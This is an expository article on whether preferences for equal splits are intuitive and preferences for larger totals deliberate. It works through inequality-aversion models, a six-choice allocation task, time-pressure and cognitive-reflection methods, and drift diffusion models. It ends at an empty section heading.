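# Is Fairness Intuitive and Efficiency Deliberate? Dual-Process Accounts of How People Divide Resources

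## Equality, efficiency and the experiments that set them against each other

Dividing money or goods equally often leaves less to divide. Redistribution can destroy part of what it moves, and paying everyone the same can weaken the incentive to produce more. Philosophers and economists have long argued about how much total wealth a society should give up for equal shares. More recently, psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have asked what individuals do when they face this conflict. Many researchers believe that people favor the equal split at first and come to prefer the larger total only after some thought. Others think that the quick response is something different, or that it is a mistake to separate quick responses from slow ones at all.

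Most of the evidence comes from small decisions. In one of them, a participant chooses between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Option A gives each person 10 points, while option B gives the participant 11 and the stranger 19. The points later turn into money, the stranger has no say, and neither person learns who the other is. Researchers write the chooser's payoff first, so the options are (10, 10) and (11, 19).

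Someone who cares about *equality*, giving everyone the same amount, takes (10, 10). Someone who cares about *efficiency*, the size of the total regardless of who gets it, takes (11, 19), because 30 points is more than 20. *Self-interest*, the wish for the largest payoff for oneself, also leads to (11, 19), though only by one point. So does *maximin*, a rule economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, under which one chooses the allocation that gives the worst-off person the most, here 11 points rather than 10. *Spite*, the wish to come out as far ahead of the other person as possible even at a cost to the total, leads to (10, 10), since being level with the stranger is better than being 8 points behind. An experimenter who sees only that someone chose the equal split therefore cannot tell whether that person values fairness or resents the stranger's good luck.

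Much of the literature uses "equity" to mean an equal split. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) has "equity" in its title but mostly uses "equality" in its text. Outside the laboratory, equity and equality can differ, because people may think it fair that someone who worked harder gets more. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews research on how merit and luck affect the way people want to share. In a simple experiment, equity and equality coincide. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) argue in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that the equal split is the natural reference point there because participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random.

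### Putting numbers on the dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt also supplied the formula that most of this research uses. For two people, the satisfaction (or "utility") that the chooser gets from an allocation is

U = own payoff − α · max(other − own, 0) − β · max(own − other, 0).

The expression max(other − own, 0) is the number of points by which the other person is ahead, or zero if they are not ahead. It measures *disadvantageous inequality*, where the chooser gets less than the other person, and α is the utility the chooser loses for each point of it. The last term does the same for *advantageous inequality*, where the chooser gets more, and β is the utility lost per point. At an equal split both terms are zero and U is just the chooser's own payoff. A person with α = 1/4 would get a utility of 11 − 1/4 × 8 = 9 from (11, 19) and 10 from (10, 10), so they would choose the equal split,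 giving up one point to avoid being behind.

Each parameter can be read as a rate of exchange. With β = 1/2, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With β = 1, the person would throw a dollar away just to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. In the model, a person who is behind would pay one dollar if doing so reduced the other person's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. If α is 4, that is 1.25 dollars.

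In the original model, α is at least as large as β, and β lies between 0 and 1, so being ahead bothers people no more than being behind does, and may not bother them at all. Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy being ahead, but left them out because they would hardly affect the markets and bargaining games that the model was meant to explain. These limits make the model less useful for sorting individuals by motive, because they exclude spite, which needs a negative β, and pleasure in seeing someone else do better, which needs a negative α. Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015), in *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, therefore kept the formula and dropped the limits. They call α "envy" and β "compassion", though either can be negative.

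Once negative values are allowed, the formula can describe a person who cares only about the total. When the other person is ahead, U reduces to (1 + α) · own − α · other, which weights the two payoffs equally if α = −1/2. When the chooser is ahead, U reduces to (1 − β) · own + β · other, which weights them equally if β = 1/2. With α = −1/2 and β = 1/2, U is always the average of the two payoffs, so the allocation with the larger total also has the larger U. Pure self-interest is α = β = 0. Maximin is α = 0 and β = 1, because U is then the chooser's own payoff when the chooser is behind and the other person's payoff when the chooser is ahead, which is always the smaller of the two.

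### The six-choice task

To roughly estimate a person's α and β, researchers give them several choices that vary in how much money they give up by choosing an equal split. The best-known set began with four choices that Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2009) devised for *Egalitarianism and Competitiveness*, a study of whether people who like equal outcomes avoid competition. The participants, mothers of preschool children in and around Munich, made the choices at home on an interviewer's laptop. The equal split was always 10 euros each. The alternatives were (10, 6), (16, 4), (10, 18) and (11, 19), and the researchers called the four games "prosociality", "costly prosociality", "envy" and "costly envy".

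Corgnet and colleagues added the choices (12, 4) and (8, 16) for an experiment with students in Madrid. In both, the chooser can give up 2 to raise the other person's payoff by 6. The other person would otherwise be far behind in the first choice and level with the chooser in the second. None of the four older choices involved paying to put someone else ahead, so they could not distinguish a person who is mildly pleased by others' gains from one who does not care at all. Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2017) used all six choices in *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, and Persson and Tinghög later adopted the set.

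Option A is always the equal split (10, 10), with a total of 20 and a utility of 10. For each choice, the table lists option B, its total, its utility under the formula, and the condition under which option A has the higher utility.

| Option B | Total under B | Utility of B | The equal split is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | 16 | 10 − 4β | β > 0 |
| (16, 4) | 20 | 16 − 12β | β > 1/2 |
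| (10, 18) | 28 | 10 − 8α | α > 0 |
| (11, 19) | 30 | 11 − 8α | α > 1/8 |
| (12, 4) | 16 | 12 − 8β | β > 1/4 |
| (8, 16) | 24 | 8 − 8α | α > −1/4 |

The conditions follow from setting the utility of B below 10. For (16, 4), 16 − 12β < 10 gives β > 1/2, and in Fehr and Schmidt's model a person with β = 1/2 is indifferent about giving a dollar away. That choice moves 6 points from one person to the other and leaves the total at 20, so it is a small *dictator game*, in which one person alone decides how to split money with a passive recipient. For (11, 19), a chooser who picks equality gives up 1 point to take 9 from the stranger, and (1 + α)/α equals 9 exactly when α is 1/8. In all three choices where option B puts the stranger ahead, the gap is 8 points, while the chooser's own payoff goes from 8 to 10 to 11. The three answers together therefore show how many points the person would give up,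 or would need to gain, to accept the same gap.

A second table shows which option each motive leads to. "Either" means that a person with only that motive would be indifferent.

| Option B | Equality | Efficiency | Spite | Self-interest | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6) | A | A | B | either | A |
| (16, 4) | A | either | B | B | A |
| (10, 18) | A | B | A | either | either |
| (11, 19) | A | B | A | B | B |
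| (12, 4) | A | A | B | B | A |
| (8, 16) | A | B | A | A | A |

Equality and efficiency conflict in only three rows, and in all three the efficient option leaves the chooser with less than the other person. No row offers something like (19, 11), where the chooser would be ahead and the total would also be larger. A participant who gives up efficiency in this task may therefore dislike inequality as such or dislike being the one with less, and spite would explain those three choices equally well. The other half of the task, where the chooser could be ahead, distinguishes a preference for equality from spite.

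Efficiency and maximin are also hard to distinguish here. They clearly differ only on (8, 16), where the total rises to 24 while the worse-off person drops from 10 to 8. Researchers need other allocations to learn which principle people follow. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) compared efficiency, maximin and inequality aversion in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*.

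Each participant makes all six choices, but a random draw picks only one for payment. The experimenters do this so that people treat each choice separately and do not use one to make up for another.

### From six answers to a motive

Researchers sort people in two ways, which can classify the same person differently. In the *model-based* method, which comes from economics, the researcher checks whether a single pair of values for α and β could have produced all six answers. Three of the choices test β, with thresholds at 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and these divide its possible values into four ranges. The other three divide α into four ranges as well. That makes 16 combinations, but six two-way choices can produce 64 patterns of answers, so 48 patterns fit no values of α and β. For example, somebody who takes (8, 16) but refuses (10, 18) gives up 2 points to raise the stranger's payoff by 6, yet will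 not raise it by 8 at no loss to themselves. Researchers who use this method drop such people from the analysis.

Everyone else is labelled by the signs of the two parameters. The label is equality if neither is negative and at least one is above zero, spite if α is at or above zero and β is at or below zero, and broadly efficiency if α is at or below zero and β is at or above zero. These signs come from the answers to (10, 6) and (10, 18), the two choices in which the chooser gets 10 points either way. The other four answers help check consistency and narrow down the values, but they do not change the label.

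This has some odd consequences. Persson and Tinghög give the pattern A, B, A, A, B, A, in the order of the tables above, as an example of equality. This person will not let the stranger get ahead and does not harm the stranger for nothing, but takes both (16, 4) and (12, 4) when there is something to gain. The pattern A, B, B, B, B, A fits an α slightly below zero and a β slightly above zero. It counts as efficiency, even though this person takes (12, 4) and so cuts the total from 20 to 16. Pure self-interest would produce the same six answers if the person happened to be kind in the two choices where kindness cost nothing. Corgnet and colleagues call such cases "weak" because the answers are compatible with a social motive but do not require one. A pure follower of maximin is indifferent about (10, 18) and could be classified under equality or efficiency, depending on which option they happened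 to choose.

The *choice-based* method, which comes from social psychology, gives a person a motive's label if at least four of their six answers fit that motive. Nobody is excluded for being inconsistent, and one or two inconsistent answers don't prevent a label, but the labels can overlap. The pattern A, B, A, A, B, A has four answers that fit equality and five that fit spite, so this method labels the person as both. Persson and Tinghög's other example, B, B, A, A, A, B, has four answers that fit spite, so its label is spite. Under the model, that pattern is impossible, because the first answer requires a β of zero or less and the fifth requires a β of at least 1/4.

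Capraro and colleagues saw no reason to prefer either tradition and reported both. Persson and Tinghög also reported both. This is a sensible precaution, because a difference between two groups that appears under only one method may be due more to the sorting rule than to what the people in the groups wanted.

### Intuition, deliberation and how researchers get at them

Researchers need additional methods to study how people choose an allocation, not just which one they choose. Psychologists use *intuition* for fast, automatic processing that takes little effort, and *deliberation* for slower, controlled and effortful processing. A *dual-process account* explains choices by the interplay of the two. Researchers cannot observe either process directly in an allocation task, so they try to limit deliberation, encourage it, or measure how much a person tends to deliberate.

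Under *time pressure*, participants must answer before a deadline. Capraro and colleagues allowed 5 seconds for each of the six choices and Persson and Tinghög allowed 7, both with a timer on the screen. The assumption is that intuition has finished by then and deliberation has not, but nobody knows exactly how long either takes. People in a hurry also make more plain mistakes.

Under *time delay*, by contrast, participants must wait a set time before answering. Capraro and colleagues made them wait at least 15 seconds. Persson and Tinghög used 7 seconds as both the maximum for the hurried group and the minimum for the delayed group, and told the delayed group to think each decision through carefully. Most studies compare the hurried group directly with the delayed group. Without a third group that decides at its own pace, they cannot show whether hurrying or waiting caused a difference.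 Capraro and colleagues did include such a group.

Under *cognitive load*, participants do a second task while choosing, such as remembering a string of digits. This takes up attention they would need to deliberate, without imposing a deadline. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) used both load and time pressure in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, a study of moral judgement and altruism. Load works only if participants keep up the second task, because someone who forgets the digits is deciding under ordinary conditions.

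The *Cognitive Reflection Test* (CRT) measures a trait of the person and does not change the allocation choices. Frederick (2005) introduced it in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* as three short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. A high score is supposed to mean that someone habitually checks the first answer that occurs to them.

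Later researchers extended the test to seven puzzles, and Capraro and colleagues rewrote these with new objects and numbers (a table and a chair that cost $150 together, for instance) so that online participants could not look up the answers. They gave the test after the allocation choices, because solving trick questions first might have put people in a reflective mood. Solving the puzzles takes some arithmetic as well as patience, so careful studies also measure numeracy or general intelligence. Researchers cannot assign CRT scores at random, as they can deadlines, so a link between scores and choices may reflect some other difference between the people.

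In the *two-response method*, the same person answers twice, first quickly and then with time to reconsider. The researcher looks at which answers change and in which direction. This method most closely matches the idea that later thought corrects a first impulse, though it depends on the first answer really being an impulse.

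## The view that equality is intuitive and efficiency takes thought

Persson and Tinghög give the fullest argument for this view. They start from psychological research that says intuition draws on what people notice automatically, such as size, distance, mood, or whether something seems good or bad. Someone choosing between (10, 10) and (10, 18) immediately notices that 18 is much more than 10. Economists call this kind of prominence *salience*, and Persson and Tinghög argue that the unequal option is more salient.

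The next step in the argument is that getting less than someone else is painful, and that people feel this pain about as quickly as they notice the difference in numbers. Salience alone would not make people avoid an option, because a large prize is salient too, but people tend to avoid an option that is both conspicuous and bad for them. In the three choices where option B puts the stranger ahead, avoiding it means taking the equal split.

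The total is less salient than equality and stirs less emotion. Persson and Tinghög think that working it out and acting on it takes some effort, because a person must add up each allocation, compare the sums, and then decide whether to override the first reaction. Someone short of time or attention may not complete these steps.

The override probably matters more than the arithmetic. Adding 10 and 18 is easy, and Corgnet and colleagues chose this kind of task partly because it takes so little mental effort. Most adults could do the sums within a deadline of several seconds. It is less obvious that they could also notice that acting on their dislike of being behind would leave the stranger with 8 fewer points, and decide against it. The argument also holds only if people care about the total once they have it in mind. Someone indifferent to how strangers fare can work out that 28 is more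 than 20 and still have no reason to prefer it.

Capraro and colleagues hold a broader version. They think people's first impulse is to care about relative shares, wanting either to be level with the other person or to be ahead. On this view, equality and spite are both intuitive, and deliberation overrides both. They base this partly on earlier studies in which people with a more intuitive style made more equal choices and more spiteful ones, and partly on contest experiments in which such people bid too much to beat their rivals. They also speculate that people compare shares automatically but have to deliberate to take totals into account. They concede that a dual-process approach cannot explain why one person's impulse is egalitarian and another's is spiteful.

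Persson and Tinghög put more weight on the dislike of being behind. They suggest that a dislike of being ahead depends on higher-level thinking because it requires imagining the other person's situation. That premise is open to doubt, since *Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity* reports that children disliked being ahead more when they had to decide quickly.

### The equality heuristic

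The idea that people think of equality first is older than these experiments. In *Equality as a Decision Heuristic*, Messick (1993) proposed that people who have to share goods or burdens use equal division as a benchmark. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that makes a decision easier, and equal division is one of the easiest sharing rules to apply. Messick added that decisions made this way can still be quite intricate.

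Much of the evidence came from tasks in which each member of a group takes what they like from a common pool. *Social Decision Heuristics, Role Schemas, and the Consumption of Shared Resources* found that about 70 to 75 percent of participants asked for an equal share. But people easily gave up this rule. When the experimenters arbitrarily gave them titles, "supervisors" took significantly more than "leaders" or "guides" did.

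Roch and colleagues (2000), in *Cognitive Load and the Equality Heuristic*, proposed that people start from an equal division and then, if they have spare mental capacity, adjust their request in their own favor. In their first study, almost everyone expressed thoughts about equality, but people with spare capacity asked for more from the pool than people without it. In the second, the thoughts occurred in the predicted order, and people's *social value orientation*, their general orientation toward others, affected their thinking only when they were not under a heavy cognitive load.

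Capraro and colleagues cite this work as evidence that concerns about equality are intuitive, and it does support that claim. It gives less support to their claim that efficiency takes thought, because the people who had the capacity to think further moved toward self-interest. Sharing the common pool equally wasted nothing, so no other division would have been more efficient.

Researchers can use the six-choice task to test whether deliberation moves people towards efficiency or self-interest, because the two favor opposite options on (12, 4) and (8, 16). If deliberation only made people more self-interested, they should choose the option that gives them more in both cases more often after deliberating.

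*Biases in Choices about Fairness: Psychology and Economic Inequality* points out that most writers who call equality a heuristic mean a moral commitment that guides decisions, not a time-saving approximation. Someone who uses equality as a shortcut should drop it when there is time to do better, but someone committed to equality may think for an hour and still choose (10, 10). The popularity of equal shares is compatible with either explanation.

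### The analogy with Greene's theory of moral judgement

The other source is the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory of how people judge moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one version, a person can hit a switch that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Greene proposed that automatic emotional responses drive *deontological* judgements, which treat some acts, such as pushing the stranger, as wrong whatever their consequences. He proposed that controlled reasoning drives *utilitarian* judgements, which favor the best overall result, here saving the five. On this theory, intuition should have the strongest effect in dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is direct and personal.

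Capraro and colleagues describe choosing to save five people at the expense of one as a choice for social efficiency. As in allocation, a quick feeling conflicts with a slower calculation of the total benefit. Persson and Tinghög also used Greene's theory to predict that hurried people would object more to selling kidneys and similar transactions, but found no such effect.

The evidence for the theory itself is weaker than it once seemed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes an experiment in which Greene's group showed people written dilemmas while digits scrolled past underneath. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Greene's group expected this to make utilitarian judgements slower, rarer, or both. According to Tinghög and colleagues, the experiment had 82 participants, and the load slowed utilitarian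 judgements by about three quarters of a second but did not make them rarer. Some later experiments did find fewer utilitarian judgements under load or time pressure, but when Tinghög and colleagues tested both methods on more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, neither changed people's judgements.

Rehren (2024), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load, Ego Depletion, Induction and Time Restriction*, combined 68 results from about 14,000 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene had predicted but was not statistically significant, and restricting the analysis to personal dilemmas like the footbridge did not change this. The psychologist Wim De Neys (2023), in *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking*, argued that critical assumptions behind models like Greene's are poorly conceived. In reply, Greene (2023), in *Dual-Process Moral Judgment beyond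 Fast and Slow*, accepted that trolley dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still maintains, mainly on evidence from patients with brain lesions, that distinct emotional and rational processes produce the conflicting responses.

Even if the theory were well established, it would be a doubtful guide to how people divide money. Refusing to push the stranger is refusing to harm him, because the push would kill him. But in the three choices where equality and efficiency conflict, choosing the larger total harms nobody else. With (10, 18) the other person gains and the chooser loses nothing, with (11, 19) both do better than under the equal split, and with (8, 16) only the chooser loses. Choosing (10, 10) leaves the other person with less, so a quick aversion to harming others could, if anything, push people toward the larger total.

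The two cases also involve different emotions. The emotion on the footbridge concerns what would happen to another person, while in Persson and Tinghög's account of (10, 18) it is the chooser's own pain at getting less. A theory of why people balk at killing gives no particular reason to expect quick envy. Dividing money among others without taking a share would be a closer parallel, because the person dividing it, like the bystander on the bridge, is not comparing payoffs with anyone. But that person cannot feel the pain of being behind, so if they still favored equality at first, something else would have to explain it.

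### One corner of a larger literature

*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024) reviews experiments on intuition and deliberation in cooperation, altruism, truth-telling, moral judgement, and the tendency to return kindness or unkindness, and combines their results statistically. From these, Capraro developed a theory in which intuition favors internalized rules related to self-preservation. Under this theory, people intuitively avoid being harmed, dislike disadvantageous inequality, and avoid harming others, especially when doing so might bring harm on themselves.

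The internalized rule resembles the earlier *social heuristics hypothesis* of David Rand and colleagues. As Corgnet and colleagues explain it, people learn the behavior that serves them well in daily life, where they meet the same people again and often benefit from cooperating, and then apply it out of habit to anonymous strangers in a laboratory. In one test, people first played repeated games in which cooperation was either profitable or not, and then played one-off games. Those used to profitable cooperation were kinder in the one-off games, but only if they had low CRT scores. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that spite might likewise become a habit wherever a person's prospects depend on rank.

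Capraro's theory fits part of the view that equality is intuitive and efficiency takes thought. A rule against falling behind would make people quick to refuse (10, 18), (11, 19) and (8, 16). But it would not make them refuse (16, 4), where they come out ahead, and it does not explain why further thought should lead anyone to care about the total. The rule against harming others could favor the larger total in some of these choices, and the theory would then need to explain which rule people follow.

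The trade-off between equality and efficiency is not a main topic of the review. In 2023, Persson and Tinghög called the research on it limited and said that current knowledge came primarily from the experiment by Capraro and colleagues. Most other studies test whether people are quick to cooperate or to be generous. Some are designed to exclude efficiency. For example, *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) uses a four-player game in which every option has the same total.

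The many experiments on cooperation cannot show whether equality is more intuitive than efficiency. In a typical one, a group does best if everyone contributes money, but each member does better by contributing nothing. Contributing is efficient, but Capraro and colleagues point out that a person may also contribute to match what others give. A person may hold back out of self-interest or spite, or because they expect nobody else to contribute and do not want to end up with less. If some of these motives are quick and others slow, hurrying people could increase or decrease cooperation. Capraro and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the results have been so inconsistent.

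### What the view predicts

If equal splits come from quick emotion and larger totals from control, brain scans should show activity in regions that researchers associate with emotion when people choose equality, and in regions associated with control or calculation when they choose efficiency. Control regions should be especially active when a person accepts less than others to increase the total. It would count against the view if people chose the larger total with no sign of extra control, or if the brain activity that accompanies choices for equality had nothing to do with emotion.

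People with high CRT scores should choose efficiency more often and equality less often than people with low scores. On the broader version of the view, they should also be less spiteful. The link between CRT scores and choices should remain after researchers control for numeracy and general intelligence. If reflective people were merely more self-interested, they would take (12, 4) and refuse (8, 16), as Roch and colleagues' model would suggest.

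If equality is intuitive, deadlines and cognitive load should both raise the share of people who take (10, 10) when the alternative leaves them behind, and a forced wait should lower it. Careless mistakes can produce the same pattern. Random answers pull any percentage toward 50, so carelessness could explain a rise from 30 percent choosing equality without time pressure to 40 percent with it, but not a rise from 60 to 70 percent. Finding no effect would count against the view, though its defenders could reply that the deadline was too long to stop people from deliberating. A positive result would not be conclusive either because, as Persson and Tinghög acknowledge, theories in which people gradually gather evidence for each option could account for the same shift.

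This view predicts that people who change their minds in the two-response method will mostly move from the equal split to the larger total. A stricter prediction is that most people who end up choosing the larger total will have chosen equality first. If they had already picked the larger total in their first, hurried answer, there would have been no egalitarian impulse for deliberation to override.

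## The view that one decision process explains both fast and slow choices

Equal splits could become more common under a deadline even if nobody has a separate intuitive system. On the single-process view, a person comparing (10, 10) with (10, 18) uses the same process whether they have two seconds or two minutes. They gather impressions in favor of each option and choose when one is far enough ahead. A deadline makes them stop sooner. Psychologists first built these models, called *evidence accumulation models*, to explain memory and perception. Economists and neuroscientists have since applied them to many kinds of choices, including how people divide money.

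### How an evidence accumulation model works

The best-known version, the *drift diffusion model*, treats a decision in progress as a point that moves up and down between two thresholds. In a choice between equality and efficiency, the lower threshold, at 0, can represent the equal split, and the upper threshold, at *a*, the larger total. Noticing that the stranger could gain 8 points pushes the point up, while noticing that one would end up behind pushes it down. The person picks the option whose threshold the point reaches first.

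The *drift*, v, is the average speed of this movement. In each short time step the point moves by v plus a random amount, because attention and feelings vary from moment to moment. A positive drift means the person prefers the larger total overall, and a bigger drift means a stronger preference. Researchers usually calculate the drift from the payoffs. *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers* (2026) compared several formulas for the drift and found that the best one combined a person's own reward with disadvantageous and advantageous inequality, the same quantities used in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Under that formula, (11, 19) is worth 1 − 8α more than (10, 10). If one point of utility equals one unit of drift, a person with α = 1/16 has a drift of 0.5 toward the efficient option.

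The distance between the thresholds, a, represents caution. When it is larger, the person needs more evidence, takes longer and chooses more consistently. Modelers usually represent time pressure by moving the thresholds closer together. The *starting point*, z, is where the point stands before the person weighs the options. A start at a/2 is neutral, and a lower start favors the equal split.

If the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability that the person chooses the efficient option is

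P = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va)).

With v = 0.5, the exponents reduce to −z and −a. For a neutral start and a = 2, z is 1, so P is 0.632/0.865, or 73 percent. Halving a to 1 moves the neutral start to 0.5, lowers P to 0.393/0.632, or 62 percent, and cuts the average decision time by about three quarters. The table adds two people with the same drift, one who starts 30 percent of the way up, nearer the equal split, and one who starts 70 percent of the way up. The last column gives the value that P approaches as the distance between the thresholds shrinks to zero.

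| Starting point | Efficient choices, a = 2 | Efficient choices, a = 1 | Limit as a shrinks to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the way up | 52% | 41% | 30% |
| 50% (neutral) | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| 70% of the way up | 87% | 80% | 70% |

The closer the thresholds, the less the drift matters and the more the starting point does. When hurried, a person with a neutral start chooses closer to chance, and their extra equal splits are just noise. The person who starts at 30 percent goes from a slight majority of efficient choices to a clear majority of equal ones when hurried. This person uses a single process with the same drift throughout, though an observer might conclude that they prefer equality intuitively and efficiency after deliberation.

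Efficient choices become less common in every row, even for the person who leans toward the larger total from the start. A decline is therefore weak evidence about what comes to mind first. A switch by the same person from mostly efficient to mostly equal choices is stronger evidence, because noise alone cannot cause it.

Time pressure does make choices somewhat noisier. In Persson and Tinghög's experiment, 18 percent of answer patterns under time pressure fitted no values of α and β, compared with 13 percent under time delay. If participants had guessed at random, the figure would have been 75 percent, so most hurried participants were still answering systematically.

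### Why a quick choice need not be an intuitive one

In this model, a strong preference moves the point to a threshold quickly, so people decide fastest when they clearly prefer one option, whichever it is. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, explained why the faster answers of people who split equally do not establish that fairness is intuitive, although several researchers have drawn that conclusion.

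The six-choice task can illustrate this point. To someone with α = 0, (8, 16) is worth 2 points less than the equal split, (10, 18) is worth the same, and (11, 19) is worth 1 point more. This person should be quick to choose equality in the first case, slowest in the second, and fairly quick to choose the larger total in the third. A researcher would therefore find that equality is fast if the study used only (8, 16), and that efficiency is fast if it used only (11, 19).

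In one experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish allocation and a more generous one. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, a statistically significant difference. But the participants chose the selfish option 64 percent of the time, so the experiment contained more easy selfish choices than easy generous ones. The gap in response times was bigger for more selfish people, and there was almost no gap for people who chose each option about half the time. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person should prefer the chosen option, selfish and generous choices were equally fast.

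They got the same result with 41 people who chose between $25 immediately and a larger amount later. Over all 216 choices, neither answer was reliably faster. When the researchers kept only 140 choices, selected to make the immediate payment more attractive, impatience looked intuitive because people took the immediate money significantly faster than they chose to wait.

Their third experiment repeated a well-known study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, which had found that people who decided quickly contributed more to a common fund. Each of 175 students had 40 units and could put any number of them into a fund shared by four people. In three versions of the game, every unit contributed paid each member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, so the contributor lost 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1 units. At 0.3, the faster half of the students contributed 14 percent of their units and the slower half 38 percent. At 0.9, the faster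 half contributed 70 percent and the slower half 58 percent. At 0.5, the rate in the original study, the slower half contributed somewhat more, but that difference could be due to chance. If cooperation were simply the fast response, the faster half should have contributed more in all three versions.

*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of the field, accepted the critique and warned against drawing firm conclusions about social preferences from response times. It also raised the simpler problem that people can decide faster in one condition than in another and still have plenty of time to deliberate.

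Krajbich and colleagues said that their results did not directly address experiments with deadlines. When the experimenter limits the time, a fast response need not mean that the choice was easy. But difficulty still matters, because it determines how strongly noise can affect people's answers. Merkel and Lohse (2018), in *Is fairness intuitive?*, used the drift diffusion model to work out when a rise in fair choices under time pressure would be clear evidence of a fair intuition. They then varied the difficulty of two-person games that people played under time pressure or delay. Time pressure did not consistently make people fairer in the situations where it should have if their intuition was to be fair.

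### What hurrying does to people with different preferences

Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, found that hurrying made selfish and generous people less alike. If people had neutral starting points, hurrying would make them more alike, since both would move toward choosing each option 50 percent of the time. The 102 participants, in Ohio and Konstanz, each made 200 choices in four blocks of 50. In one block they had 2 seconds to choose, in another they had to look at the options for 10 seconds first, and in the other two they could take as long as they liked. The chooser was always ahead of the other person and could give up 2 to 10 points to raise the other's payoff by 3 to 57.

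Chen and Krajbich estimated β for each person in each condition. Under time pressure, the more generous half of participants became more generous, and the more selfish half became more selfish. The forced wait made selfish people less selfish. It also made generous people slightly less generous, but that change could have been due to chance.

Neither a neutral start nor the starting points in the table can produce this pattern. Those in the table stay at the same percentage of the distance between the thresholds, so a person whose start and drift both favor one option would become less extreme when hurried, like the person who went from 87 to 80 percent. In Chen and Krajbich's simulations, the start instead stayed at a fixed distance from the midpoint, so it became relatively closer to one threshold as the thresholds narrowed. With a drift of 0.2 and a start 0.25 above the midpoint, reducing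 a from 2 to 1 raises the probability of the favored choice from 71 to 79 percent. Chen and Krajbich's explanation depends on both a bias and a start that stays at a fixed distance from the midpoint.

They tested the bias on data that they had not used to identify it. First they divided people by whether time pressure made them more selfish or more generous than time delay did. Then they fitted the drift diffusion model to the untimed choices alone, with the generous threshold at 0 and the selfish one at 1. The group that became more selfish had a starting point of 0.547, and the group that became more generous had one of 0.403. In the first group, 40 of 56 people leaned in the expected direction, as did 30 of 46 in the second. This is good evidence that a person's initial lean is a real and fairly stable trait, though about three people in ten leaned the other way.

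Allowing a biased start improved the model's fit for 71 of the 102 participants, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The biased model also predicted new choices better than the neutral one for both groups, although a simple statistical model with no decision process did slightly better still for the selfish group. The evidence from the delay condition is weaker. As Chen and Krajbich acknowledge, many people probably decided well before the 10 seconds were up and then waited, so nobody knows how long those decisions took.

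The experiment also provides little evidence on whether people favor equality or efficiency. The generous option was always the more equal one, and in 45 of the 50 combinations of cost and benefit it also had the larger total, so people who leaned toward it could have been favoring either principle.

### Opposite first inclinations can cancel out

If people have different starting points, an average can hide how time pressure affects individuals. Suppose some people resemble the person in the table whose efficient choices fall from 52 to 41 percent under time pressure. Others start nearer the larger total and drift toward equality, so their efficient choices rise from 48 to 59 percent. With equal numbers of both, efficient choices stay at 50 percent overall. If 60 percent are of the first kind, efficient choices fall by only about 2 points, although each person's rate changes by 11. A large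 experiment can therefore find no average effect even when people have strong first inclinations, and a small average shift toward equality does not show that equality comes first for most people.

An experiment can detect whether time pressure shifts people's choices in opposite directions only if it tests the same people with and without time pressure, as Chen and Krajbich did. Persson and Tinghög compared two separate groups, so they could measure only the average effect.

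Researchers disagree about why people differ. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) proposed that people look first at what matters most to them, and that a deadline leaves them less time to look at the rest. In their experiment, 60 people chose between an unequal allocation and a default of $50 each, with either 1.5 or 10 seconds to decide. Time pressure cut generous choices from 41 to 37 percent, but not in two repetitions of the experiment. An eye tracker showed that hurried participants looked disproportionately at their own payoff during the first 0.3 seconds.

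Teoh and colleagues then fitted two accumulation models, one with a biased start and one that used each person's moment-to-moment eye movements. The biased-start model did not reliably predict how a person's generosity would change under time pressure (a correlation of 0.22 between predicted and actual changes), while the eye-movement model did (0.48). Simulations suggested that fitting a model that ignores attention can make the effect of an early glance look like a biased start. In a second experiment, 200 people clicked to reveal the payoffs and sometimes had to reveal a particular one first. They were more generous when they had to reveal the other person's payoff first than when they had to reveal their own first, but only under time pressure.

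These results weaken Chen and Krajbich's explanation more than the single-process view, because attention affects the same accumulation of evidence. They also suggest why people in a hurry might favor (10, 10). A person who looks only at their own payoffs sees 10 against 10 in one choice and 10 against 11 in another, and cannot tell that the alternative has a larger total until they look at the stranger's payoffs.

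### Does one model fit intuitive and deliberate decisions?

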